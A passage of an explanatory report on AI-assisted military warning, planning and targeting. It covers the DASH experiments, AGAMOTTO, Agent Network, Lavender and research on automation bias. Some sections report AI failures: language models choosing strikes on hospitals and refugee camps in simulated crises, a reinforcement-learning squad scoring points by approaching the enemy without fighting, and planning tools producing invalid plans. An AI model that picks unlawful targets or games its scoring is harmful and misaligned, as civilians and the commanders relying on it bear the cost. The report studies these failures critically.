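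Both models were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in August 2026, so newer ones may do much better. It would still be worth comparing them with a simple rule. An alarm that is right 26 per cent of the time can justify a precaution that takes little effort, but the model has added little if an alarm raised without it would be right 21 per cent of the time.

### Why warnings go unused

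Accuracy is only part of what makes a warning succeed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) also asks whether the warning reached the right people and whether they were willing to act on it.

False alarms make commanders less willing to act on warnings. Under the cost-loss rule, many precautions are worth taking at a probability of 20 per cent, so four out of five warnings at that level will be false. Ten independent warnings at that level will all be false about one time in nine. After ten false alarms in a row, a commander may conclude that the system is broken even if it is perfectly calibrated. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its reserves for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egypt did attack that October, Israel had ordered a general mobilisation only hours earlier.

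*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that military plans should not depend on a clear warning arriving in time. In an interview with the US Army War College, Copple said that confirmation normally comes "in the form of being attacked".

Vague wording makes it harder to decide what a warning justifies. At 3:03 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, told other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating networks of mobile phones. It said that this, together with other signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity" (Michigan Public, 2025). That phrase gave no probability, and "could" fits a 2 per cent chance as well as a 60 per cent one. The Shin Bet had sent a team to the south to prepare for a possible infiltration, but the team was far too small for the attack Hamas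 launched about three and a half hours after the message.

The Israeli military's investigation found at least five warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that intelligence officials found a plausible explanation for each. Officials dismissed the activation of 45 SIM cards because a similar number had been activated a year earlier without an attack. Intelligence officials also believed Hamas did not want a war, according to DW.

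Explaining signs away one at a time can hide their combined weight. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 1,000, and each of five independent signs is twice as likely before an attack as on other nights. Seeing all five multiplies the odds by 32 and raises the chance to about 3 per cent. An attack would still be unlikely, but the cost-loss rule would justify any precaution costing less than 3 per cent of the loss it would prevent. The calculation overstates the risk if the signs share an innocent cause, such as an exercise.

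Even a clear and credible warning may achieve little if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Davis concludes that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies gave a general warning of a major al-Qaeda attack in the United States, and that officials believed it but did not take protective measures to match the threat, partly because of the cost and inconvenience. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* similarly criticizes the response to warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, arguing that NATO strengthened its posture only after the war began.

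Commanders can decide in advance how to respond to each level of warning. For example, a 20 per cent chance of an attack might require a named battalion to double its guard within two hours. This speeds up decisions and makes clear who is responsible. But an enemy who discovers the rule can trigger it repeatedly, perhaps by switching on phones, until the troops are tired or stop taking the warnings seriously.

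A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If the enemy sees extra guards and calls off the attack, the record shows a warning with no attack after it. A defence of US terror alerts in War on the Rocks raised this possibility, and Davis calls such cases "aborted positives". Suppose a system issues 100 warnings, 70 of them about attacks that would otherwise have happened. If the response leads the enemy to cancel 30, only 40 attacks follow, and the system appears to be 40 per cent accurate instead of 70. Retraining the model on those results would make its predictions worse, because it would learn to treat the signs of 30 real plans as harmless.

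Intercepted messages and captured documents sometimes show that an enemy cancelled an attack, but often no such evidence is available. Developers can measure the system's accuracy more reliably by running it for a few months without showing commanders its forecasts, then comparing those forecasts with what happens. But if the early results are good, each further week of the trial means withholding warnings that could save lives.

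## Generating and comparing courses of action

Once a commander knows about a target or expects an attack, the staff has to work out how to respond. A course of action is one possible plan for what forces should do, when and with what. A staff working by hand usually has time to develop two or three. Software can produce hundreds in the same time, but someone still has to find out which would work.

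### Stating the goal and the limits

Planning software needs a goal it can score plans against. "Stop the missile attacks" is too vague, so the staff might enter "destroy the launcher before 14:40" and state how much risk to aircraft they would accept. They also enter constraints that every plan must meet. For example, aircraft must have enough fuel to get home, bombs must fall at least a set distance from any hospital, and two fighters must stay in reserve.

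The software cannot account for a goal that nobody has entered. If friendly troops need a bridge tomorrow but the software has no record of it, the highest-scoring plan may destroy the bridge to trap the launcher. A planner who attended the morning briefing would probably see the mistake at once. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle. In COA-GPT, the researchers' testbed, leaders direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map, which may leave less room for misunderstanding than a paragraph of text.

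### Optimisation, simulation and language models

Optimisation software searches for the plan that scores highest while meeting all the constraints. It works best for assigning and scheduling, where the number of combinations quickly becomes too large for people to compare. There are more than 3.6 million ways to send ten aircraft to ten targets, one each.

Comparing courses of action can help even with only two aircraft. Suppose aircraft A can reach a launcher in 8 minutes and a radar in 10, while aircraft B can reach the launcher in 9 minutes and the radar in 30. If the staff send the nearest aircraft, A, to the launcher, B takes 30 minutes to reach the radar. If they send B to the launcher and A to the radar instead, the aircraft reach the launcher one minute later but the radar 20 minutes sooner.

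A simulator plays out a plan step by step, including the enemy's possible responses, and repeats this many times with different random events. It is useful for questions about how moves affect each other, such as whether an escort will arrive before enemy fighters do. If one plan succeeds in 74 of 100 runs and another in 70, the difference could easily be due to chance. More runs would show whether it is, but they wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about where the enemy's radar is.

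A language model can turn written guidance into goals and constraints, suggest kinds of plan that an optimiser's designers did not include, and write the final order. It is less reliable at coordinating dozens of aircraft, tankers and take-off times, but it can call an optimiser for that. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour giving language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order that partner nations are allowed to see, over building one large model that does everything.

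### Checking and ranking the options

Before ranking the plans, software can reject any that break a rule, such as sending an aircraft beyond its range. This catches a problem only if someone has written a rule for it and the data is right. In the invented launcher case, the rocket battery would have passed an ammunition check because the count was from that morning.

Ranking also requires someone to decide what each outcome is worth. Suppose an aircraft has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, and the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of shooting the aircraft down. A rocket battery has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and puts no aircrew at risk. If destroying the launcher adds 100 points and losing the aircraft subtracts 100, the aircraft scores 80 − 10 = 70 and the battery scores 60. If losing the aircraft subtracts 300, its score falls to 50 and the battery ranks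 first. A commander who sees only the order of the two options can't tell how close they were or what penalty the software used.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force tested planning tools in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, developers built software for one part of battle management alongside the operators who would use it. The first round, which Executive Gov (2025) reported on in June, tested software that helped operators recognise which objects called for action. The Air Force said the software made this work seven times as fast without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

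The second round, in July, covered the choice of weapons for a known target. Captain Steven Mohan explains in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) that people find this slow because a single attack may need weapons on two different aircraft, plus a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, and the planner has to find them all. Six company teams and one military team built tools that ranked the available options, usually with reasons.

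Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times as fast in plans per minute, but the wait for a set of options was 120 times shorter. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, gave a speed-up of 16 times. His figure may be lower because the final demonstrations measured people working with the tools.

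According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would need 100 hours.

One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 plans would not work. Claude said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that some plans, for example, used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. He described the errors as subtle, which makes them harder to catch. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting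 Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* called some of the options "bad or nonsensical".

The third round, in September, produced the best-known figures. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning a long-range strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

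| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute; "up to 90%" faster |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97 per cent is the score of one of several tools, and the Air Force did not publish the other scores. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Henley doesn't identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. Blind judging would have made the result much more convincing, since the service organised the experiment and hopes to use the tools.

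The conditions also favoured the software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One operator had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. In a real operation, that preparation could take longer than the 19 minutes the tool saved, unless the data arrived in a form the software could use.

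Because of these conditions, 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how well experienced staff plan familiar missions. The software's result still has some value, because war also brings unfamiliar problems and too much to read. The third round can't show whether developers had solved the problem with clouds, because the simulation didn't fully include weather and organisers therefore announced effects such as airfield closures manually.

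Even with a 97 per cent success rate, the plans still need checking. If each plan independently had a 3 per cent chance of failing, about a quarter of all ten-plan sets would contain at least one bad plan. Plans from the same program are unlikely to fail independently, since a missing weather rule could spoil all ten. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

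Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan, so the tools can save no more than the time that step takes (Amdahl's law). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round in which a Space Force member led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the exercise, but it gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, for which viability will be harder to judge.

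### AGAMOTTO

Small units have less help with planning than an air operations centre. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that would let a small-unit leader test a plan in simulation before carrying it out. The prototype takes the positions and route from a map application that US forces already use, recreates them in a simulator and plays out the mission. The Army wants such a tool in Next Generation Command and Control.

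The first tests used about ten soldiers on each side in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin. The system recreated the friendly squad and moved it along the leader's route. This could help a leader estimate how long the march will take, at what range the shooting may start and where to evacuate casualties. However, the simulated soldiers can't take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery fire, any of which could change the result.

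Corbett also tried to make the software find its own plan through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points and gradually favours those that earn more. The task was to destroy the enemy squad, and the results had to be ready within six hours to be useful. Training took 3.8 hours on a single computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed, but the squad it controlled never killed anyone.

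Four variations took between 2.6 and 3.5 hours, and none found a successful plan. Only two led to significant fighting. In one, the squad took losses without killing an enemy, and in the other, it killed an average of one enemy soldier and lost an average of 0.5 of its own per run. Corbett thinks training probably settled too early on behaviour that was better than similar alternatives but far from the best.

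Three versions of the training averaged about 8 points with no deaths on either side, and the scoring may have contributed to this. Destroying a ten-man enemy squad earned 9.5 points (5 for the squad and 0.45 for each soldier). Each decision that brought the friendly squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and a run allowed up to 5,000 decisions, so approaching without fighting could earn as much as 10. If this explanation is right, the software did well at the goal set by its scoring table, which differed from the goal the leader had in mind.

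Corbett proposes starting the training from the leader's own plan and letting the software improve it. This could greatly reduce the search, but the idea is untested. Training also starts from an assumed enemy position, so if the enemy squad moves during the three or four hours of training, the finished plan may be out of date. Corbett plans a study with real leaders of whether the system saves them time or effort.

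### Agent Network

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps, such as searching databases and calling other software, to reach a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, and the project builds on work by Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

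Continuous scanning could remove the wait for an analyst to notice a new report, but an option that appears "within seconds" may still rest on old data if the report was already out of date when it arrived.

Errors can also build up over a series of steps. If an agent took ten steps and each had an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, it would complete all ten correctly 82 per cent of the time. Checks between steps could raise that figure, for instance by comparing a target's coordinates with the original report before the agent looks for aircraft.

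Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes the software executive Vishal Sikka, who argued in 2025 that language models can perform only a limited number of operations for each piece of text they produce, and so cannot reliably solve sufficiently complex problems. This objection is weak against agents that can work through many steps and pass the hard calculations to an optimiser. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that many offices were letting people build their own agents and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing of Agent Network, but its announcement included no error rates or measured times.

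### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

There is more time to save in planning air strikes than in a ten-minute search for a launcher. The US military's air tasking cycle turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights, and its timeline dates from the Vietnam War. The hours in the table come from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, except those for final preparation, which are the time between the order and the first flights.

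| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Outside their study | Choosing objectives |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60–36 | Keeping one current list and producing briefings | Checking intelligence and agreeing priorities |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48–18 | Gathering data and building the schedule | Planning missions and coordinating with units |
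| Writing and sending orders | 18–12 | Filling in routes, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Review and approval |
| Final preparation | 12–0 | Little of the physical work | Loading weapons, fuelling aircraft and briefing crews |
| Flying | 0 onwards, for 24 hours | Outside their study | The flights themselves |
| Assessment | During and after the flights | Comparing reports and images | Getting new images of the target |

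A target may not be attacked for three or four days, because the order covers a full day of flights. According to a first-hand account, this delay frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to attack a couple of dozen targets already on file.

AI most clearly saves time in allocation, where planners decide which aircraft go where and in what order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect allocation to take a few hours with AI instead of 12 to 18. Parcel companies already solve similar problems every day, but not under enemy attack. An air planner also has to match each bomber with escorts, tankers and aircraft that jam enemy radar, so changing one flight can disrupt many others.

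The total saving depends on which stages speed up. If allocation takes three hours and writing the orders takes one instead of six, the cycle falls from 72 hours to between 52 and 58. Halving the 24 hours for target development would save only about six more hours, because weapons planning starts halfway through that stage. The cycle would still take about two days, including 12 hours for guidance, 12 to 18 for choosing weapons and planning missions, and 12 for final preparation.

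Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose the weapons and plan the tactics for each mission, work that requires experienced people. They think it can bring together the data those people need. But if squadrons keep their records in their own spreadsheets, correcting the schedule may take hours even if calculating it takes minutes.

Faster scheduling may help most after the target list closes, 36 hours before the flying day. Suppose a commander adds 20 targets 12 hours after it closes. Software could rework the schedule in minutes and show which existing targets would lose their aircraft. Planners could then approve the swap while units still had time to prepare. But if a new target needs a weapon stored at another base, or every suitable tanker is already in use, the software can only flag the problem.

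A shorter cycle also leaves less time for a target to change between selection and attack, but only if staff keep the target list current. Planners now keep separate copies of the list in spreadsheets and slides, and someone working from an old copy could plan a strike on a building that is now on the no-strike list.

### Language models and unlawful targets

In DASH, people gave the tools a problem to start from. A language model that proposes targets as well as plans brings a further risk, because it could propose an unlawful target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 for this risk, using a method adapted from other researchers' work on escalation.

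In each simulated crisis, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station. Each model played 30 crises, ten in each of three regions.

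| Model | Crises with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per crisis | Dual-use strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilian objects, so even one such choice is serious. The six countries could take a total of 252 actions per crisis, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. The models usually avoided civilian targets, but not reliably. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly in strikes on dual-use targets, which can be lawful depending on the military gain and the expected harm to civilians.

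Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a harm score based on the average number of civilian deaths in three real incidents. The scores ran from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that does well on a single question may still make worse choices later in a long crisis. Because the scores don't account for warnings, the time of day or how many people are nearby, they can't be used to predict deaths, but they are useful for comparing models.

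Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The study also had no human comparison group, and the models played governments rather than advising a staff with lawyers. All three models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would choose a civilian target. Military versions may also behave differently from the public ones. The method is still useful, because a military could run the same crises with any model it plans to use, and with its own officers for comparison.

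A separate program can block many unlawful options without relying on the model's judgement. For example, it can reject every plan that targets a hospital on the no-strike list. This protection fails when the list is incomplete or the hospital's coordinates are wrong.

### What a ranked list leaves out

If software generates 300 plans and shows a commander three, it has already rejected 99 per cent of them. The three may also be nearly identical, because an optimiser that finds a good plan will usually find many small variations on it. If all three send the same aircraft to the same target by slightly different routes, the commander is choosing only the route.

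An option wrongly left off the list is harder to notice than one wrongly included. In the invented launcher case, a phone call revealed that the rocket battery had run out of the right rockets. If its record had instead shown no rockets when the battery had just received a new supply, the battery would not have appeared on the list, and nobody would have had a reason to phone.

The list can also leave out whole types of response. Software that matches weapons to targets can compare bombs with rockets, but it won't suggest jamming the launcher's communications, following it back to its base or waiting for a better image unless someone has included those options. Waiting may be the best option when the apparent launcher might be a bus.

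Developers can make a list of options more useful by requiring the options to differ in an important way, such as the weapon, the timing or the risk to civilians. They can include waiting as a standard option and show which options would rank first if the commander gave more weight to protecting aircrews. The software could also list the options it rejected because of missing or old data, with the age of each record, so that an officer knows which battery to phone for an update.

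## How commanders and staffs check a recommendation

A recommendation becomes an order only after people have checked it and an officer with the authority to approve it has done so. In the hypothetical launcher case, this took nine of the 33 minutes between the truck's appearance and the explosion. Commanders can shorten the checks in several ways, but most of these shortcuts reduce the chance of catching a mistake.

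### Six steps and how to shorten them

An analyst first confirms that the software has identified the object correctly. If there is time, intelligence agencies then vet the target by checking the information about it. Staff estimate how many civilians the attack could harm, and a lawyer advises whether it would be legal. An officer of the required rank then approves or rejects the attack. If the officer approves it, staff send the order to the crew that will carry it out.

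| Step | A way to save time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst confirmation | Decide before all the reports arrive | Evidence that might have changed the label |
| Target vetting | Do it weeks ahead, or skip it | Recent information, or the outside check altogether |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Calculate it in advance for a building and a weapon | Knowledge of who is there now |
| Legal advice | Agree rules in advance for a type of target | A lawyer's view of an unusual case |
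| Approval | Delegate it to a lower rank | A wider view of other operations and political effects |
| Transmission | Send the order straight to the crew's computer | A conversation in which the crew might notice a mistake |

Running steps in parallel usually sacrifices less than any of these. Suppose staff in the launcher case need three minutes to confirm the vehicle's identity, two to estimate the danger to civilians, and one for legal advice and the remaining checks. The lawyer needs the first two results, but staff can produce those at the same time, which cuts the total from six minutes to four. If the vehicle turns out to be a fuel tanker, the estimate was wasted work but did no harm.

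The other three minutes were spent waiting for a busy officer. If a second officer could approve the strike, the decision would take four minutes instead of nine, and the bomb would land at 14:28 instead of 14:33.

*JP 3-60* advises commanders to make as many decisions as possible before an urgent target appears. It also suggests giving authority to the headquarters that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. That headquarters may know more about the launcher than its superiors do, but less about a special forces team that is about to cross the area.

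Checks can continue after approval. The crew should keep confirming the target's identity until it releases the weapon, and staff can cancel the attack if new information arrives and the link still works.

### Target vetting

In target vetting, intelligence analysts check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate and current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) set out the procedure for US forces. A command sent its proposed targets to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and NGA. Each agency reviewed nine elements of the file, including the target's location, its function, its importance to the enemy and the sources for these claims. It then voted to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain.

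An agency with no information of its own had to abstain and explain why. If an agency didn't reply, staff could not record that as an abstention and had to tell the officer validating the target that the vote was missing. These rules let a commander distinguish agreement from silence. For example, one vote to concur and three abstentions would mean only one agency could support the claim.

Agencies normally had ten working days to respond, or 48 hours if the command could justify an urgent request. Each session covered about 20 targets, so 1,000 targets would have taken about 50 sessions. Software that proposes targets faster does not increase the number of agency analysts available to vet them.

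The agencies voted only on whether the intelligence described the target correctly. In the next step, validation, staff considered whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They validated a target once for planning and again for attack, because the situation could change in between.

For deliberate targeting, the standards also required each command to set its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind its targets. When the intelligence on a target passed that limit, staff had to notify the validating officer and take the target off the list. The target was supposed to go through vetting and validation again before it could return.

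Commanders could skip vetting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against it and warned that skipping it could significantly increase commanders' risk. Two years later, *JP 3-60* described vetting as optional and recommended reserving it for targets that staff were especially likely to misidentify or that might also have civilian uses. It argued that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave too little time for the riskiest targets.

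Reserving vetting for risky targets is sensible if staff can tell which ones they are. But a clinic wrongly recorded as a barracks may look like a routine target, so nobody would send it for vetting. Commands could estimate how often this happens by also vetting a random sample of the targets that seem routine.

### Civilian harm and the rank required

To estimate civilian harm, trained staff consider the weapon, the aim point, the surrounding buildings and how many people are likely to be there. Software can calculate the blast area in advance, but the number of people inside it changes with the time of day and as people flee or take shelter. If staff assume an office is empty at 3 a.m. when families are sleeping there, their estimate will be far too low.

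The estimate also affects who can approve the attack. *JP 3-60* requires commanders to refer a target to the defense secretary or the president if the expected harm exceeds the criteria for their region. It also says the estimate alone should not determine the decision.

Until 2018, US doctrine also used a preset number of expected civilian deaths as a cut-off for approving strikes. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that such a figure forced officials to discuss before a campaign how much harm was acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous. A preset figure saves time because staff know at once who can approve a strike, but they may treat it as an allowance. If the limit is ten deaths, a strike that will probably kill nine civilians may get too little scrutiny.

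### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco reported that the Army had a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. A team of 20 who did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each, if every decision needed only one person.

The team could spend less time on the easy cases. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 targets are obvious mistakes that take ten seconds each to dismiss. That uses two and a half of the team's 20 hours of labour and leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. But a single officer who had to approve all 100 would have only 36 seconds for each, and two lawyers who divided them would have 72 seconds, however many analysts the team added.

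If all 1,000 cases needed ten minutes each, the Army would need 167 people working without a break to check them in an hour. It could spread these people across several headquarters, or do much of the work beforehand. A staff could study 1,000 bridges and bunkers over several months, then use the hour to confirm that nothing important had changed. It could not study vehicles in advance if the software had only just found them.

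### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People may check a recommendation badly even when they have enough time. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led them to reject it, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups had an average age of about 22, and everyone had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was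 correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

Each participant identified ten aircraft after five practice rounds. The results below cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, when participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
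| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row are lower than those in the third because the second row also includes rounds in which the AI was right. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and practice scores. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing.

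West Point's training may explain the remaining difference, but the experiment can't establish this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and their survey took a median of 12 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about officers late in a long shift.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. According to the paper, the analysis counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 rounds, and 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, it counted cadets who kept a correct first answer as rejecting correct advice, and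 the 44 per cent figure greatly overstates their aversion.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, while the public responded about equally to both descriptions. It makes sense to give more weight to a well-tested system, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it could not improve a cadet's answers.

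People can defer far more to advice when they have no way to check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to attack. A robot gave random advice. Participants reversed most of the decisions that the advice contradicted, and their accuracy fell substantially. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, which may be one reason they changed their answers less often.

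More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 97 per cent of plans are valid, as with the best tool in the DASH experiments, an officer who spends 72 seconds on each will see a bad one about every 40 minutes. The 30 or so good plans in between make it hard to check each new one as carefully as the first.

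### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A separate system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home. Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings to attack. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report said that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically".

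Sources told +972 Magazine that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct. It then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

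That check would catch a woman on the list, but it couldn't show whether a man belonged to Hamas. If the error rate in the sample applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were mistakes.

Checking every name for 20 seconds takes 206 hours. Ten minutes each would have taken about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working 12 hours a day could have finished in just over ten days. If the sources' account is accurate, the length of the list does not by itself explain such short checks. The army also decided how many people to assign to the work and how much checking to require.

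The delay between an alert and a strike caused a separate problem. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., but by then he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. The alert may have been correct, but it was seven hours old. Officers only sometimes reconfirmed a target's location before a strike.

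Estimates of civilian harm could also be out of date. According to the same investigation, software took the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it according to how many had left the neighbourhood. This method misses families who have moved in to shelter with relatives.

The Israeli military replied that its systems only assist analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported the military's position that people make the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds are probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. Without records of how long officers spent on each target, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

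The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Training might help if officers trusted Lavender too readily. But if commanders had decided to accept its error rate, an officer who approved a target after a 20-second check was following their policy, and checks would improve only if commanders changed it.

### Approving each strike or setting limits beforehand

The main argument for decision support is that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor has said that gathering data used to take almost all of their time. Suppose gathering the information on a target takes 50 minutes and checking it takes ten. If AI cuts the gathering to five minutes, the same staff could check each target for 55 minutes, or they could keep the ten-minute checks and process four times as many targets. Official claims about Maven have mostly been about speed and the number of targets, which suggests commanders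 value the second option.

Critics argue that approval then becomes a formality. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing in September, where Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene in time. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) argues that policymakers have given decision support software little scrutiny because they wrongly presume it preserves human control.

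Much of this debate concerns "meaningful human control", the idea that people need enough understanding, time and power to influence what a system does. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow for military use because it assumes that people will manage machines closely. It proposes "meaningful human command", which builds on the mission-type orders that many Western armies use. The commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk but leaves the method to others.

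For example, a commander might authorise a battalion to attack missile launchers in one district until 18:00, provided that a drone has seen the launcher within the past two minutes and nobody else is within 300 metres. The battalion would refer every other case to headquarters. The commander can set these limits before the fighting starts, when there is time to consult lawyers and consider what might go wrong.

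Commanders cannot foresee every case when they set limits in advance, and they may set them carelessly. Abraham's sources said that the Israeli army had decided in advance that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender marked. Giving orders this way also relies on subordinates to notice when following an order would no longer serve its purpose. For example, a battalion commander may see that refugees have started to cross the district, which software may fail to detect. Hepworth and colleagues give a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of the principles behind this style of command, so their proposal is easier to apply to officers using decision support than to machines acting alone.

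The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research body at the US National Defense University, recommends building human influence into each stage of a decision instead of concentrating it at a single point. People would help choose the software's goals, question the options it produces, approve the attack and watch it unfold. This gives them more chances to catch a mistake but takes more of their time.

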